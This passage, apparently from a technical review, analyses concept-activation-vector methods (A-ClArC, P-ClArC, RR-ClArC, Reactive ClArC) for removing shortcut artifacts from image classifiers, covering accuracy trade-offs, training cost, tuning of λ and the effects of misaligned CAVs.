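Fine-tuning loses no clean accuracy here because r is always zero in clean images. If the activations vary in every direction, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose two equally common classes are centered at +1 and −1 along a useful direction, and images vary around these centers with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear classifier is then correct with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose also that the artifact direction forms an angle θ with the useful direction. A classifier that ignores the artifact can use only directions at right angles to it. Along the best of these, the class centers lie sin θ from the midpoint, so the classifier's best possible accuracy is Φ(sin θ).

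| Cosine between artifact and useful direction | Best accuracy when ignoring the artifact |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 67% |

Clean accuracy therefore falls only a little when the overlap is moderate, but much more when it is large. This calculation applies to RR-ClArC with a very large λ, and a smaller λ would keep some of both the useful feature and the shortcut. A-ClArC also pushes the head to rely less on the CAV direction, because its map overwrites the activation along that direction in every transformed image.

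### Measured overlap in a network

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva and colleagues examined how large the overlap can be in practice. They used FunnyBirds, the computer-generated birds, with ten classes and ten kinds of background object as artifacts. The objects appeared in half of the training images of class 0 and in no other class. To estimate the CAVs, they rendered the same birds with and without each object, so differences between the birds could not distort the result.

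Entanglement varies greatly from one artifact to the next, even within one layer of one network. For EfficientNet-B0, the cosines between the ten CAVs and the average feature directions of the ten classes ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. One object's CAV had a cosine of 0.90 with class 2, 0.84 with class 7 and −0.80 with class 4, but only 0.70 with class 0, the only class the object had appeared with. Another object's CAV stayed between −0.28 and 0.33 for all classes.

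The problem may be unusually severe in the bird experiment. A network that distinguishes only ten classes may use few directions in its last layers, which makes a new object less likely to have a separate direction. An object can also cover part of the bird. In a related experiment, a green box hid the beak in some pictures, so adding the box did change the beak feature. But the researchers also found overlap in a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC 2019. Some clean images with pale skin or white patches had high activations along the CAV for light reflections, and these patches may matter for the diagnosis.

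Entanglement is a plausible but unproven explanation for the accuracy losses in the twelve settings of Dreyer and colleagues, because nobody has measured the overlap there. The network's head may also affect the losses. RR-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.6 points for VGG-16, 2.1 for ResNet-18 and 2.7 for EfficientNet-B0, and A-ClArC's losses followed the same order. VGG-16's longer head may give it more ways to replace a lost feature than the single-layer heads of the other two networks.

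### Reactive ClArC

*Reactive Model Correction* also proposes limiting the damage that P-ClArC does to clean images by applying the projection only when it is needed. For example, horse pictures often contain hurdles, but always suppressing the hurdle direction may weaken the model's response to stripes, which it needs to recognize zebras. Reactive ClArC runs the image through the network, selects which artifacts to remove, and then repeats the later layers with only those artifacts' directions projected out. If it selects none, it keeps the original prediction.

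Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions for applying the correction. The class condition applies it when the model predicts a class associated with the artifact. The artifact condition applies it when a linear SVM detects the artifact in the activations. They also tested requiring both.

In one test, a green box was added to a third of the training images of one of two bird classes, and those images were relabeled as the other class. The resulting ResNet-18 was 98.8 percent accurate on clean birds and 12.1 percent accurate on birds with the box. P-ClArC raised accuracy on birds with the box to 100 percent but lowered accuracy on clean birds to 40.1 percent, because the box direction overlapped with features of the other class. The reactive version that conditions the correction on class did not help, because the clean birds that needed those features triggered the correction. The version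 that conditions it on the artifact was 97.6 percent accurate on clean birds and 97.0 percent accurate on birds with the box. On VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, however, neither P-ClArC nor any reactive version improved accuracy on birds with the box.

The researchers also corrected networks trained on ISIC 2019 for three real artifacts at once: band-aids, skin markings and reflections. They measured accuracy on clean images and on test images with a reflection pasted onto each.

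| Network | Test images | Vanilla | P-ClArC | Reactive, class condition | Reactive, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-18 | reflection | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG-16 | reflection | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | reflection | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 63.0 |

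Accuracy understates the damage from P-ClArC. EfficientNet-B0 still classified 51.5 percent of the clean images correctly, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0 to 8.5. Assigning every image to a single class that makes up 51.5 percent of the data would give the same values. The F1 score would be 68 for that class and zero for the other seven, which averages to 8.5.

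Requiring both conditions kept clean accuracy within a point of the vanilla model's, but left nearly all of the shortcut in place for ResNet-18. The class condition alone was the better compromise. It raised accuracy on images with a reflection by 8 to 28 points, but lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images by almost 7 points. The researchers acknowledge that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger the correction when it is needed, and that projecting out a direction can still harm useful features in images that contain the artifact. They did not compare Reactive ClArC with A-ClArC or RR-ClArC.

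### Correcting "tench" without harming "digital clock"

Dreyer and colleagues tested the single-class option of RR-ClArC on ImageNet by correcting the timestamp for "tench" only. To find the classes most at risk from a broader correction, they added timestamps to images of all classes and picked the 20 classes whose scores rose most for each network. "Web site" came first for all three networks. "Digital clock" made the list for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 but not ResNet-18, and some listed classes, such as "bathing cap", had no obvious connection with text.

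The researchers then compared each corrected model's clean accuracy on these 20 classes with that of the vanilla model:

| Method | Effect on the timestamp-sensitive classes |
|---|---|
| A-ClArC | accuracy fell for all three networks |
| P-ClArC | accuracy fell for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 but rose for ResNet-18 |
| RR-ClArC, "tench" only | no significant change |
| Pixel-mask penalty, "tench" only | no significant change |

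Applying RR-ClArC to all classes of VGG-16 lowered accuracy on the sensitive classes about as much as A-ClArC and P-ClArC did. The protection therefore comes from restricting RR-ClArC to "tench", not from the gradient penalty itself. Accuracy rose for ResNet-18 with P-ClArC because the method adds some of the timestamp direction to images that have a below-average amount of it, which can help classes that rely on related features.

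This kind of damage can easily go unnoticed in overall accuracy. Twenty classes make up 2 percent of ImageNet, so a loss of 10 points in each of them would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The average losses in the twelve settings may also fall mostly on a few classes, which would matter in a skin classifier if one of them were melanoma.

The experiment measured accuracy only on clean images, so it does not show whether correcting "tench" alone removes enough of the shortcut. After this correction, a timestamp no longer raises the "tench" score but still raises the "web site" score, so a timestamped picture of another object may still be misclassified. Restricting the correction to one class makes most sense when the artifact pushes images towards that class far more than any other, as the timestamp did with "tench" because of the relabeled pictures.

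## Training time and tuning effort

RR-ClArC is more accurate than A-ClArC on images with the artifact, but it requires more computation. Each epoch takes somewhat longer, but most of the extra computation comes from the search for the penalty weight λ.

### Where each method spends its time

The correction methods add the following to an ordinary training step:

| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
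| A-ClArC | one vector operation on the activations in the forward pass |
| RR-ClArC | a backward pass from the class scores to the CAV layer, and an update that differentiates through the resulting gradient |
| Pixel-mask penalty | the same, but through the whole network down to the pixels |
| P-ClArC | no fine-tuning; one vector operation per image when the model is in use |

A-ClArC's vector operation adds little computation. For a CAV with 512 entries, it takes about 1,000 multiplications at each position of the feature maps, or 200,000 per image at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, compared with about 15 billion for the network itself.

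P-ClArC only requires a CAV. Delzer and Bender computed pattern-CAVs in seconds, even without a graphics card, and usually trained an SVM in a few seconds. They also fine-tuned their models after the projection, an optional step that took at most 25 epochs and typically one or two minutes with training sets of about 800 images.

### Seconds per epoch

Dreyer and colleagues timed all the methods on one Nvidia V100 graphics card and averaged over ten runs. The table shows seconds per epoch, and the last column shows how much longer RR-ClArC takes than vanilla training.

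| Network | Data set | Vanilla | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Pixel-mask penalty | RR-ClArC: extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 277.5 | 296.2 | 304.8 | 412.8 | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | Bone Age | 91.4 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 147.8 | 2.4% |
| VGG-16 | ISIC 2019 | 110.0 | 110.0 | 113.4 | 218.7 | 3.1% |
| VGG-16 | CelebA | 39.8 | 40.4 | 66.3 | 73.2 | 66.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 262.1 | 255.1 | 267.8 | 327.9 | 2.2% |
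| ResNet-18 | Bone Age | 88.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 0.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ISIC 2019 | 105.6 | 105.6 | 106.6 | 114.9 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CelebA | 27.2 | 27.8 | 35.2 | 42.1 | 29.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 265.9 | 266.4 | 277.2 | 1,476.5 | 4.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Bone Age | 88.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 998.3 | 1.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ISIC 2019 | 105.1 | 105.7 | 107.7 | 1,382.7 | 2.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CelebA | 30.4 | 30.7 | 46.7 | 126.8 | 53.8% |

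A-ClArC takes about as long as vanilla training. The largest difference between them is 6.7 percent, for VGG-16 on ImageNet, with a reported uncertainty of 4.3 points. The P-ClArC runs also indicate how noisy the timings are. The researchers fine-tuned those models in the ordinary way before applying the projection, so their epochs should take as long as vanilla ones, but the measured times differ by up to 2.6 percent.

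Dreyer and colleagues report that RR-ClArC increased training time on VGG-16 by an average of about 20 percent, which they attribute partly to the extra backward pass. The increase was 2 to 10 percent on three data sets and 67 percent on CelebA. The other two networks show the same pattern. Across all three networks, RR-ClArC added about 50 percent on CelebA and 3 percent on the other data sets.

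The paper does not explain why CelebA is different, but the vanilla times suggest a reason. VGG-16 needs about eight times as many multiplications per image as ResNet-18, yet an epoch on the X-rays took 91 seconds with VGG-16 and 88 with ResNet-18, so the network's arithmetic cannot account for most of that time. Loading and preparing the images probably does, and the graphics card can do some extra work when it would otherwise be idle. On CelebA, VGG-16 took 46 percent longer than ResNet-18, so the card was probably idle less and the extra work added to the total time. If this is right, the low overheads on the other data sets depend on slow image loading, and someone with a faster data pipeline should expect an overhead closer to that on CelebA.

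The arithmetic of the extra backward pass accounts for little of the 29 percent overhead. With two classes, ResNet-18's final layer has only 1,024 weights and two bias terms, so a second pass through it should take almost no time. Much of the overhead probably comes from how the software builds and stores the longer computation, which a better implementation might reduce.

Delzer and Bender measured a 10 to 100 percent increase in training time per epoch, depending on the layer. With a CAV at an earlier layer, the backward pass is longer and the update has to differentiate more of the network twice. Dreyer and colleagues report timings only for the last convolutional layer, where RR-ClArC is fastest.

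The pixel-mask penalty increased training time on average by 73 percent for VGG-16 and 24 percent for ResNet-18. The slowdown was much larger for EfficientNet-B0, where training on the skin images took 13 times as long as vanilla training. Dreyer and colleagues call this an increase of up to 1,300 percent, but that figure is the total time relative to vanilla training, so the increase is about 1,200 percent. They traced the slowdown to the parameter update, where the chain of operations to differentiate seems to grow considerably.

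EfficientNet-B0's activation functions may contribute to this. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 use ReLU, whose slope is constant on either side of zero, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. EfficientNet-B0 uses smooth activation functions with a nonzero second derivative, which adds terms at every layer when the software differentiates twice. RR-ClArC avoids most of this extra computation because it differentiates twice only through the model head.

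### The cost of searching for λ

Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 values of λ for RR-ClArC, from 50 to 10¹² in alternating steps of two and five. At 10 epochs per value, a full search takes 220 epochs, against 10 for a single A-ClArC run. The measured epoch times give the following totals for VGG-16, without the time for validation:

| Data set | One A-ClArC run | RR-ClArC with 22 values of λ |
|---|---|---|
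| Bone Age | 15 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| ISIC 2019 | 18 minutes | 6.9 hours |
| ImageNet | 49 minutes | 18.6 hours |
| CelebA | 7 minutes | 4.1 hours |

Training on all twelve combinations of network and data set takes about 4 hours in total for A-ClArC and 98 hours for RR-ClArC. Most of the difference comes from RR-ClArC's 22 runs per combination. Its longer epochs add very little, since 22 runs of A-ClArC would take 92 hours. Searching 22 values for the pixel-mask penalty would take about 330 hours, nearly three quarters of them on EfficientNet-B0.

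The ImageNet figures may be too low for a full pass through the data. Covering all 1.1 million training images in a 277-second epoch would require about 4,000 images per second, far more than a V100 can normally process with VGG-16. The timed epochs probably covered only part of the training set.

The search for λ also weakens one of the main arguments for correcting a model instead of retraining it. Dreyer and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained their original models for 100 epochs on the X-rays, 150 on the skin images and 40 on CelebA. A single correction takes only 10 epochs, but the full search takes more epochs than the original training on any of these data sets. Retraining would still require a cleaned data set, so RR-ClArC may save human labor even when it saves no computing time.

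A-ClArC has its own settings, including the share p of samples that receive the artifact and, in one version, the ratio for mixing activations with the artifact. Trying five values of p would take 50 epochs, and combining them with three mixing ratios would take 150. The 22-fold difference is therefore between a tuned method and an untuned one. Still, p lies between 0 and 1, while the useful values of λ can span several orders of magnitude. Both methods also require choosing a layer, which multiplies the training time of either search.

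Tuning effort grows quickly when researchers tune everything at once. Delzer and Bender varied the layer (13 options), the class used to compute the CAV (2), the type of CAV (2) and the method for reducing the feature maps (3), for 156 combinations in total. For RR-ClArC they also searched λ from 0.1 to 10⁷ and tried two forms of the penalty. A full grid with nine powers of ten for λ and both penalty forms would have 2,808 combinations, before counting the choice of class vector. Some of their RR-ClArC runs needed more than 200 epochs to converge, because they trained until validation accuracy stopped improving. They did not test A-ClArC.

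Two changes would shorten the search for λ. Since the layers up to the CAV are frozen, each image produces the same activations in every epoch if training does not randomly crop or flip the images. One could compute these activations once, store them and train only the model head for each value of λ. For VGG-16 and the 20,000 skin images in the training set, they would take up about 8 gigabytes. Storing activations would also speed up A-ClArC. The second change is to use short runs to rule out values of λ that are clearly too high, since a large λ takes effect within about one epoch.

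### Why λ is so large

The best values of λ were far above those in the two-feature example, where λ = 10 nearly removed the ruler weight:

- For VGG-16, the best value was 10⁸ on the X-rays and 5 · 10⁸ on the skin images and CelebA.
- For ResNet-18, it was 5 · 10⁹ on the X-rays, 10¹¹ on the skin images and 5 · 10⁸ on CelebA.
- For EfficientNet-B0, it was 5 · 10¹¹ on both the X-rays and CelebA.

The largest of these is 5,000 times the smallest. Dreyer and colleagues do not explain the size of the values, so the following explanation is an inference from their published figures.

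The main reason is probably that the penalty squares a small number. In the vanilla models, the average magnitude of the sensitivity along the CAV ranged from about 0.0009 to 0.008, assuming the published figures are in thousandths. Squaring gives roughly 10⁻⁶ to 7 · 10⁻⁵. For the penalty to start at around 1, a typical order of magnitude for a classification loss, λ would have to be between about 15,000 and 1.2 million.

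The short fine-tuning phase calls for an even larger λ. The researchers used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ in nearly all their correction runs. In the two-feature example, the penalty multiplies the ruler weight by 1 − 2αλ at each step. With α = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 1, the weight shrinks by 0.02 percent per step, so halving it would take about 3,500 steps, even if the classification loss did not oppose the change. With λ = 100, it would take about 35 steps.

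These two effects may not fully explain the best values, which are at least 400 times as large as the sensitivities alone would require, and in some cases over a million times. The software may compute the penalty on a smaller scale than the published sensitivities. For example, ResNet-18 averages each feature map over its 49 positions before the final layer. Averaging the sensitivity over those positions instead of summing it would make it 49 times smaller and the squared penalty about 2,400 times smaller.

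The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may explain part of the difference between networks. Dreyer and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent, where a larger λ produces proportionally larger steps and eventually makes training unstable. They trained EfficientNet-B0 with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. With Adam, a very large λ can outweigh the classification loss but does not make the steps much longer, which would fit EfficientNet-B0's high λ values.

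### Could normalization make λ transferable?

If a good λ for one model also worked for others, the search would be unnecessary. Scaling every CAV to length 1 seems an obvious way to make λ transferable, because the penalty would no longer depend on the length of h. This matters for the signal-CAV, which Dreyer and colleagues define as a sum over images, so its length grows with the number of images.

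But a CAV of length 1 leaves the penalty dependent on the scale of the activations. In the two-feature example, encoding the ruler as r = 0.2 with a weight of 15, instead of r = 2 with a weight of 1.5, leaves the scores unchanged but can change the penalty:

| CAV | Penalty with r = 2, w = 1.5 | Penalty with r = 0.2, w = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled to length 1 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 15² = 225 |
| Difference of means | (1.5 · 2)² = 9 | (15 · 0.2)² = 9 |

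If the CAV is the difference of the group means, ā⁺ − ā⁻, the penalty stays the same because the vector shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. The product of the gradient and this CAV also estimates how much a typical artifact changes the class score, and the estimate is exact if the head is linear. The unscaled difference of means is therefore a better candidate than a vector of length 1 for making λ transferable, though this remains to be tested.

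Normalizing the gradient too gives the cosine-similarity version of the penalty, which is independent of both scales. Delzer and Bender included this version in their search, but their best settings still did not transfer between data sets, or even between two versions of the same data set with different artifact distributions. Their validation sets were tiny, which may have contributed by making the choice of settings partly random.

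Even with normalization, the suitable λ can still vary. The classification loss opposes the penalty more strongly when the artifact predicts the class more reliably. With random signs, the average penalty adds up the squared sensitivities of all classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes while CelebA has two. The suitable λ also depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned with RR-ClArC for 10 epochs and selected λ separately for each network and data set.

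Measuring the scale may be more practical than removing it. Following Ross and colleagues' rule for the pixel-mask penalty, one can compute the classification loss and the unweighted penalty on a few batches before fine-tuning, then divide the loss by the penalty to get a starting value for λ. RR-ClArC may need a value well above this starting point because its training phase is short. Testing five values spaced a factor of ten apart would cover four orders of magnitude in 50 epochs instead of 220. Values of λ from another implementation are a poor substitute. Delzer and Bender searched only values below the lowest of the best values listed above, yet RR-ClArC still came second in their comparison of five methods for correcting shortcuts.

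## What happens when the direction is wrong

No value of λ can correct for a CAV that points in the wrong direction. RR-ClArC penalizes only the gradient along the CAV, so the penalty can miss part of the artifact, and it also applies to useful features that lie partly along the CAV.

### How much of the artifact can survive

Let u be the true artifact direction and v the CAV, both scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them, so that cos θ is the alignment. The true direction splits into a part along the CAV and a remainder:

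u = cos θ · v + sin θ · e,

where e has length 1 and is at right angles to v. Write g for the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. If fine-tuning succeeds completely, g · v = 0, and the sensitivity to the real artifact is

g · u = sin θ (g · e),

which can be as large as sin θ times the length of g.

| Cosine between CAV and artifact | Largest remaining sensitivity, as a share of the gradient's length |
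|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 14% |

In Dreyer and colleagues' VGG-16 tests, overall alignment was below this range for the regression-based CAVs (under 0.6) and above it for the signal-CAVs (over 0.9).

The bound is a worst case. The remainder e still correlates with one class in the training data, so the head can lower the classification loss by using it, and the gradient can therefore have a larger component along e than a random direction would. With 512 activations, a random direction at right angles to v would typically have only about 4 percent of its length along e.

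The second error concerns the part of the CAV that has nothing to do with the artifact. Splitting v in the same way gives

v = cos θ · u + sin θ · d,

where d is at right angles to the true direction. The penalty is then (cos θ (g · u) + sin θ (g · d))². A model that already ignores the artifact has g · u = 0 but still pays sin²θ (g · d)². At a cosine of 0.6, that is 64 percent of what it would pay if the CAV pointed entirely along d, and at 0.9 it is 19 percent. The penalty reaches zero only when

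g · u = −tan θ (g · d).

If the model uses d for its real task, it can satisfy this condition only by responding to the artifact with the opposite sign.

### A shortcut that reverses

In the two-feature example, the true ruler direction is (0, 1). Suppose the estimate is h = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine with the true direction is 0.8. A linear head with no gradient along h must have weights perpendicular to h, so its score is proportional to 0.8s − 0.6r. A malignant lesion with a ruler now scores 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the model classifies it as benign. In the corrected model, a ruler counts as evidence that a lesion is harmless. This is worse in a clinic than the biased model's false alarms for benign lesions with rulers, because doctors place rulers beside the lesions that worry them.

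With a cosine of 0.95, the same lesion stays on the right side. The direction and the size of the error both matter:

| CAV | Cosine | Head with zero penalty | Malignant, ruler | Benign, ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | s | +1 | −1 |
| (0.31, 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.95s − 0.31r | +0.33 | −1.57 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8s − 0.6r | −0.4 (wrong) | −2.0 |
| (−0.62, 0.78) | 0.78 | 0.78s + 0.62r | +2.03 | +0.47 (wrong) |

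The filter-CAV in the last row comes from the earlier example with correlated noise. It tilts away from the lesion feature, so the model still uses the shortcut, but less strongly. A pattern-CAV can instead tilt towards the lesion feature. In the earlier example where lesions with a ruler also tended to be more obvious cancers, the difference of means was (1, 2). Its cosine with the ruler direction is 0.894, and the head with zero penalty gives a malignant lesion with a ruler a score of zero. Any larger tilt towards the lesion feature makes the model miss that lesion.

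These heads have no bias term and no remaining penalty. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for a finite λ, with a ruler in half of the malignant images, the lesion weight fixed at 1, and a bias that can adjust.

| λ | Ruler weight, correct CAV | Ruler weight, CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Score of malignant lesion with ruler, CAV (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.14 | +1.21 |
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.57 | +0.17 |
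| 10 | 0.007 | −0.73 | −0.05 |

At λ = 0.1, the wrong CAV does better than the correct one because its lesion component pushes the ruler weight down further. As λ grows, the ruler weight falls below zero and the shortcut reverses. This reproduces the turning point Dreyer and colleagues observed, which doesn't occur in the example with a correct CAV. A somewhat larger bias would classify all four kinds of image correctly even at λ = 10, and training could find it if the lesion weight were free to grow. However, harder lesions with a ruler could still be misclassified.

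Holding the lesion weight fixed also hides the penalty's effect on the lesion feature. The biased head's gradient, (1, 1.5), points almost along (0.6, 0.8). Removing its component along that direction leaves −0.08s + 0.06r, so the penalty alone would nearly remove the lesion feature along with the ruler, and the classification loss has to restore it.

### The same error in A-ClArC

A-ClArC trains the head to give the right answer after a shift along the CAV. If the CAV is wrong, real artifacts do not produce that shift. With h = (0.6, 0.8), the map to the artifact mean moves a malignant lesion without a ruler from (1, 0) to (1.96, 1.28). This adds only 64 percent of a ruler and almost doubles the lesion feature. A benign lesion without a ruler moves from (−1, 0) to (0.68, 2.24). Its lesion feature now looks malignant, but its label is still "benign".

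In general, if the CAV has a cosine of cos θ with the mean shift, the map adds on average cos²θ of the real artifact to clean images of the affected class. It also adds an unrelated shift of cos θ sin θ times the artifact's length:

| Cosine | Share of the artifact added | Unrelated shift, relative to the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 39% |

Both quantities go to zero as the CAV becomes orthogonal to the artifact. RR-ClArC lacks this safeguard because it applies its full penalty to any vector it receives. A-ClArC still overwrites the clean images' features along the CAV, but if p is below 1, the head also trains on unmodified images.

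In the two-feature example with p = 0.5, a lesion weight of 1 and h = (0.6, 0.8), A-ClArC ends with a ruler weight of about −0.31. The shortcut reverses, but the model still classifies all four kinds of image correctly. This accuracy depends on the unmodified images. At p = 0.9, the ruler weight falls to about −1.3, and the model misclassifies malignant lesions with a ruler and benign lesions without one.

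One study has varied the type of CAV for A-ClArC. In *PATCLARC*, the first version of *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Weber and colleagues (2022) used a small network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The artifact was a digit color on MNIST, and either a white box in the corner or a faint "8" over the whole picture on CIFAR-10. In one series, they added the artifact to 10 percent of the images of one class. In a second, they added it to 1 percent of the images of every class and relabeled those images as the target class. This backdoor creates a stronger shortcut because the artifact is the only feature that fits the new label.

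The table shows accuracy, in percent, on test sets with the artifact in images of all classes, after five epochs of fine-tuning with the CAV at the input:

| Artifact | Series | Uncorrected | A-ClArC, filter-CAV | A-ClArC, pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint digit | one class | 60.9 | 66.4 | 71.1 |
| White box | one class | 42.1 | 62.5 | 73.0 |
| Digit color | one class | 47.3 | 86.4 | 87.3 |
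| Faint digit | backdoor | 28.2 | 49.4 | 65.4 |
| White box | backdoor | 16.4 | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| Digit color | backdoor | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 73 percent. The filter-CAV therefore recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the white box in one class, and the pattern-CAV recovered nearly all of it. The choice of CAV made little difference on MNIST, where the filter-CAV was slightly ahead for colors in one class after the first convolutional layer (81.1 against 79.5 percent). Neither CAV removed the color backdoor.

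With filter-CAVs, A-ClArC lost at most 0.3 points of clean accuracy in any of these tests, and on CIFAR-10 they always helped to some degree. The typical failure was therefore an incomplete correction, with no visible damage to the rest of the model. This supports the view that A-ClArC fails more mildly, but it is weak evidence for a medical classifier because the networks were small and the artifacts simple.

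A better-aligned direction can still lower clean accuracy. In the same study, P-ClArC with a pattern-CAV at the input lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2 to 9 points, while the filter-CAV barely changed it. The pattern-CAV matches the artifact's pixels more closely, but ordinary images also vary along that direction, and a fixed projection removes this variation too.

### CAV types in RR-ClArC

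Dreyer and colleagues compared CAV types for RR-ClArC on VGG-16, using their three inserted artifacts. Signal-CAVs gave significantly higher accuracy on biased images for all three, with standard errors below one point. The researchers conclude that the penalty needs a well-aligned CAV to reach every part of the artifact.

The later version of the paper by Pahde and colleagues extends the comparison to three networks and four types of filter-CAV: lasso, ridge, logistic regression and SVM. It covers brightened hand X-rays and a timestamp on 1 percent of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. The table compares the pattern-CAV with the filter-CAV that had the highest biased accuracy in each setting, which favors the filters. All values are percentages.

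| Data set | Network | Best filter-CAV | Clean: vanilla / filter / pattern | Biased: vanilla / filter / pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | VGG-16 | SVM | 78 / 69 / 78 | 50 / 70 / 75 |
| Bone Age | ResNet-18 | logistic | 76 / 73 / 75 | 48 / 74 / 67 |
| Bone Age | EfficientNet-B0 | SVM | 79 / 79 / 74 | 46 / 50 / 61 |
| ISIC, timestamp | VGG-16 | logistic | 82 / 82 / 80 | 28 / 37 / 69 |
| ISIC, timestamp | ResNet-18 | logistic | 84 / 83 / 76 | 54 / 60 / 73 |
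| ISIC, timestamp | EfficientNet-B0 | ridge | 87 / 87 / 86 | 55 / 55 / 61 |

Pattern-CAVs led in five of the six settings, by 5 to 32 points. The largest lead, for the timestamp on VGG-16, is hard to explain by tuning, because the search picked the same λ of 10⁷ for all five CAV types. (The vectors may still differ in length, which also changes the strength of the penalty.)

Both harms appear in these results. On the timestamp, the filter-CAVs barely lowered clean accuracy but left most of the shortcut in place. On the X-rays with VGG-16, ridge, logistic regression and SVM lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 9 points, while the pattern-CAV did not lower it and raised accuracy on biased images more. The filter-CAVs must have penalized features that the model needed for clean X-rays. Lasso avoided most of this loss, but its λ was a fifth of the SVM's, and it gained only 5 points on biased images.

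The exception is ResNet-18 on the X-rays, where logistic regression beat the pattern-CAV by 7 points. That is about five times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of test images does not explain it, but tuning might. The best λ for the pattern-CAV was 5 · 10⁹, the highest value in the search, and Dreyer and colleagues reached 74.2 percent with a signal-CAV on the same network and artifact. On EfficientNet-B0, the best λ was at the upper limit for three of the four filter-CAVs, so a wider search might have helped them instead of the pattern-CAV.

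Results on two other measures mostly match those for accuracy. For the timestamp on VGG-16, the share of the heatmap on the artifact was 62 percent before correction, 54 to 60 percent with filter-CAVs and 26 percent with the pattern-CAV. On the other two networks, it hardly changed with any CAV. Pahde and colleagues also computed the TCAV score with each image's true change in activations and reported its distance from the neutral value of 0.5. On the X-rays with VGG-16, that distance fell from 0.29 to about 0.25 with filter-CAVs and 0.14 with the pattern-CAV.

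Pattern-CAVs reportedly score consistently better on these measures, but the timestamp on VGG-16 is a counterexample. Logistic regression reduced the TCAV distance to 0.07 and the pattern-CAV only to 0.10, yet the model corrected with the pattern-CAV was 69 percent accurate on biased images, compared with 37 percent for the model corrected with logistic regression. TCAV uses only the sign of the model's sensitivity to the concept, not its size, so even a score computed along the true direction can miss a large remaining shortcut.

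The choice of layer matters too. When Pahde and colleagues repeated the VGG-16 corrections with a CAV at each convolutional layer, the pattern-CAV consistently did better only in the layers closer to the output.

On real artifacts, the differences nearly disappear. Pahde and colleagues corrected networks trained on ISIC 2019 for band-aids, rulers and skin markings, and tested them on images with a pasted artifact. For VGG-16:

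| Artifact | Vanilla | Filter-CAVs | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 75 | 76–78 | 79 |
| Ruler | 72 | 74–77 | 79 |
| Skin marking | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A lead of one or two points is inconclusive with a test set of about 2,500 images. On EfficientNet-B0 the filter-CAVs had no effect, while the pattern-CAV for band-aids lowered accuracy from 87 to 84 percent on clean images and from 82 to 79 percent on images with a band-aid. Since accuracy fell on both kinds of image, the correction may have removed something other than the artifact, perhaps because the difference of means also captured other features of the lesions with band-aids. On ResNet-18 the pattern-CAV reduced the TCAV distance for rulers from 0.45 to 0.35, but for band-aids only from 0.47 to 0.46.

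There was also less to correct in these tests. The vanilla VGG-16 lost 8 to 11 points with a pasted artifact, compared with 54 with the timestamp. The strong evidence for pattern-CAVs therefore comes from artifacts that researchers inserted, a condition that favors this type of CAV.

### Artifacts that need more than one direction

An artifact can have more than one true direction, because its variants may move the activations differently. A band-aid can be blue or beige, for example, and a collar can be open or buttoned. Suppose an artifact has two equally common variants whose shifts have the same length and are at right angles. A CAV computed as the difference of means lies halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. A head that responds to one variant with +1 and to the other with −1 has no gradient along this CAV, so RR-ClArC corrects nothing. With n such variants the cosine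 is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four of them. Neither a filter-CAV nor a pattern-CAV can fix this, because no single vector is close to all the variants.

*Reactive Model Correction* gives an idea of how large this variation is. Bareeva and colleagues measured the sample-wise alignment for two ResNet-18 networks, using CAVs from paired images and from ordinary subsets of the data:

| CAV | Green box on birds | Light reflection on skin images |
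|---|---|---|
| Pattern, paired images | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Pattern, data subset | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Filter, paired images | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Filter, data subset | 0.04 | 0.33 |

With paired images, the pattern-CAV is the average of the true changes, so its score is probably near the best that one vector can achieve. For the reflections, its score is only 0.62, and most of the remaining gap comes from variation between images. Some of this variation is harmless, as with a dark timestamp on a dark background, but some may come from the artifact having several real directions.

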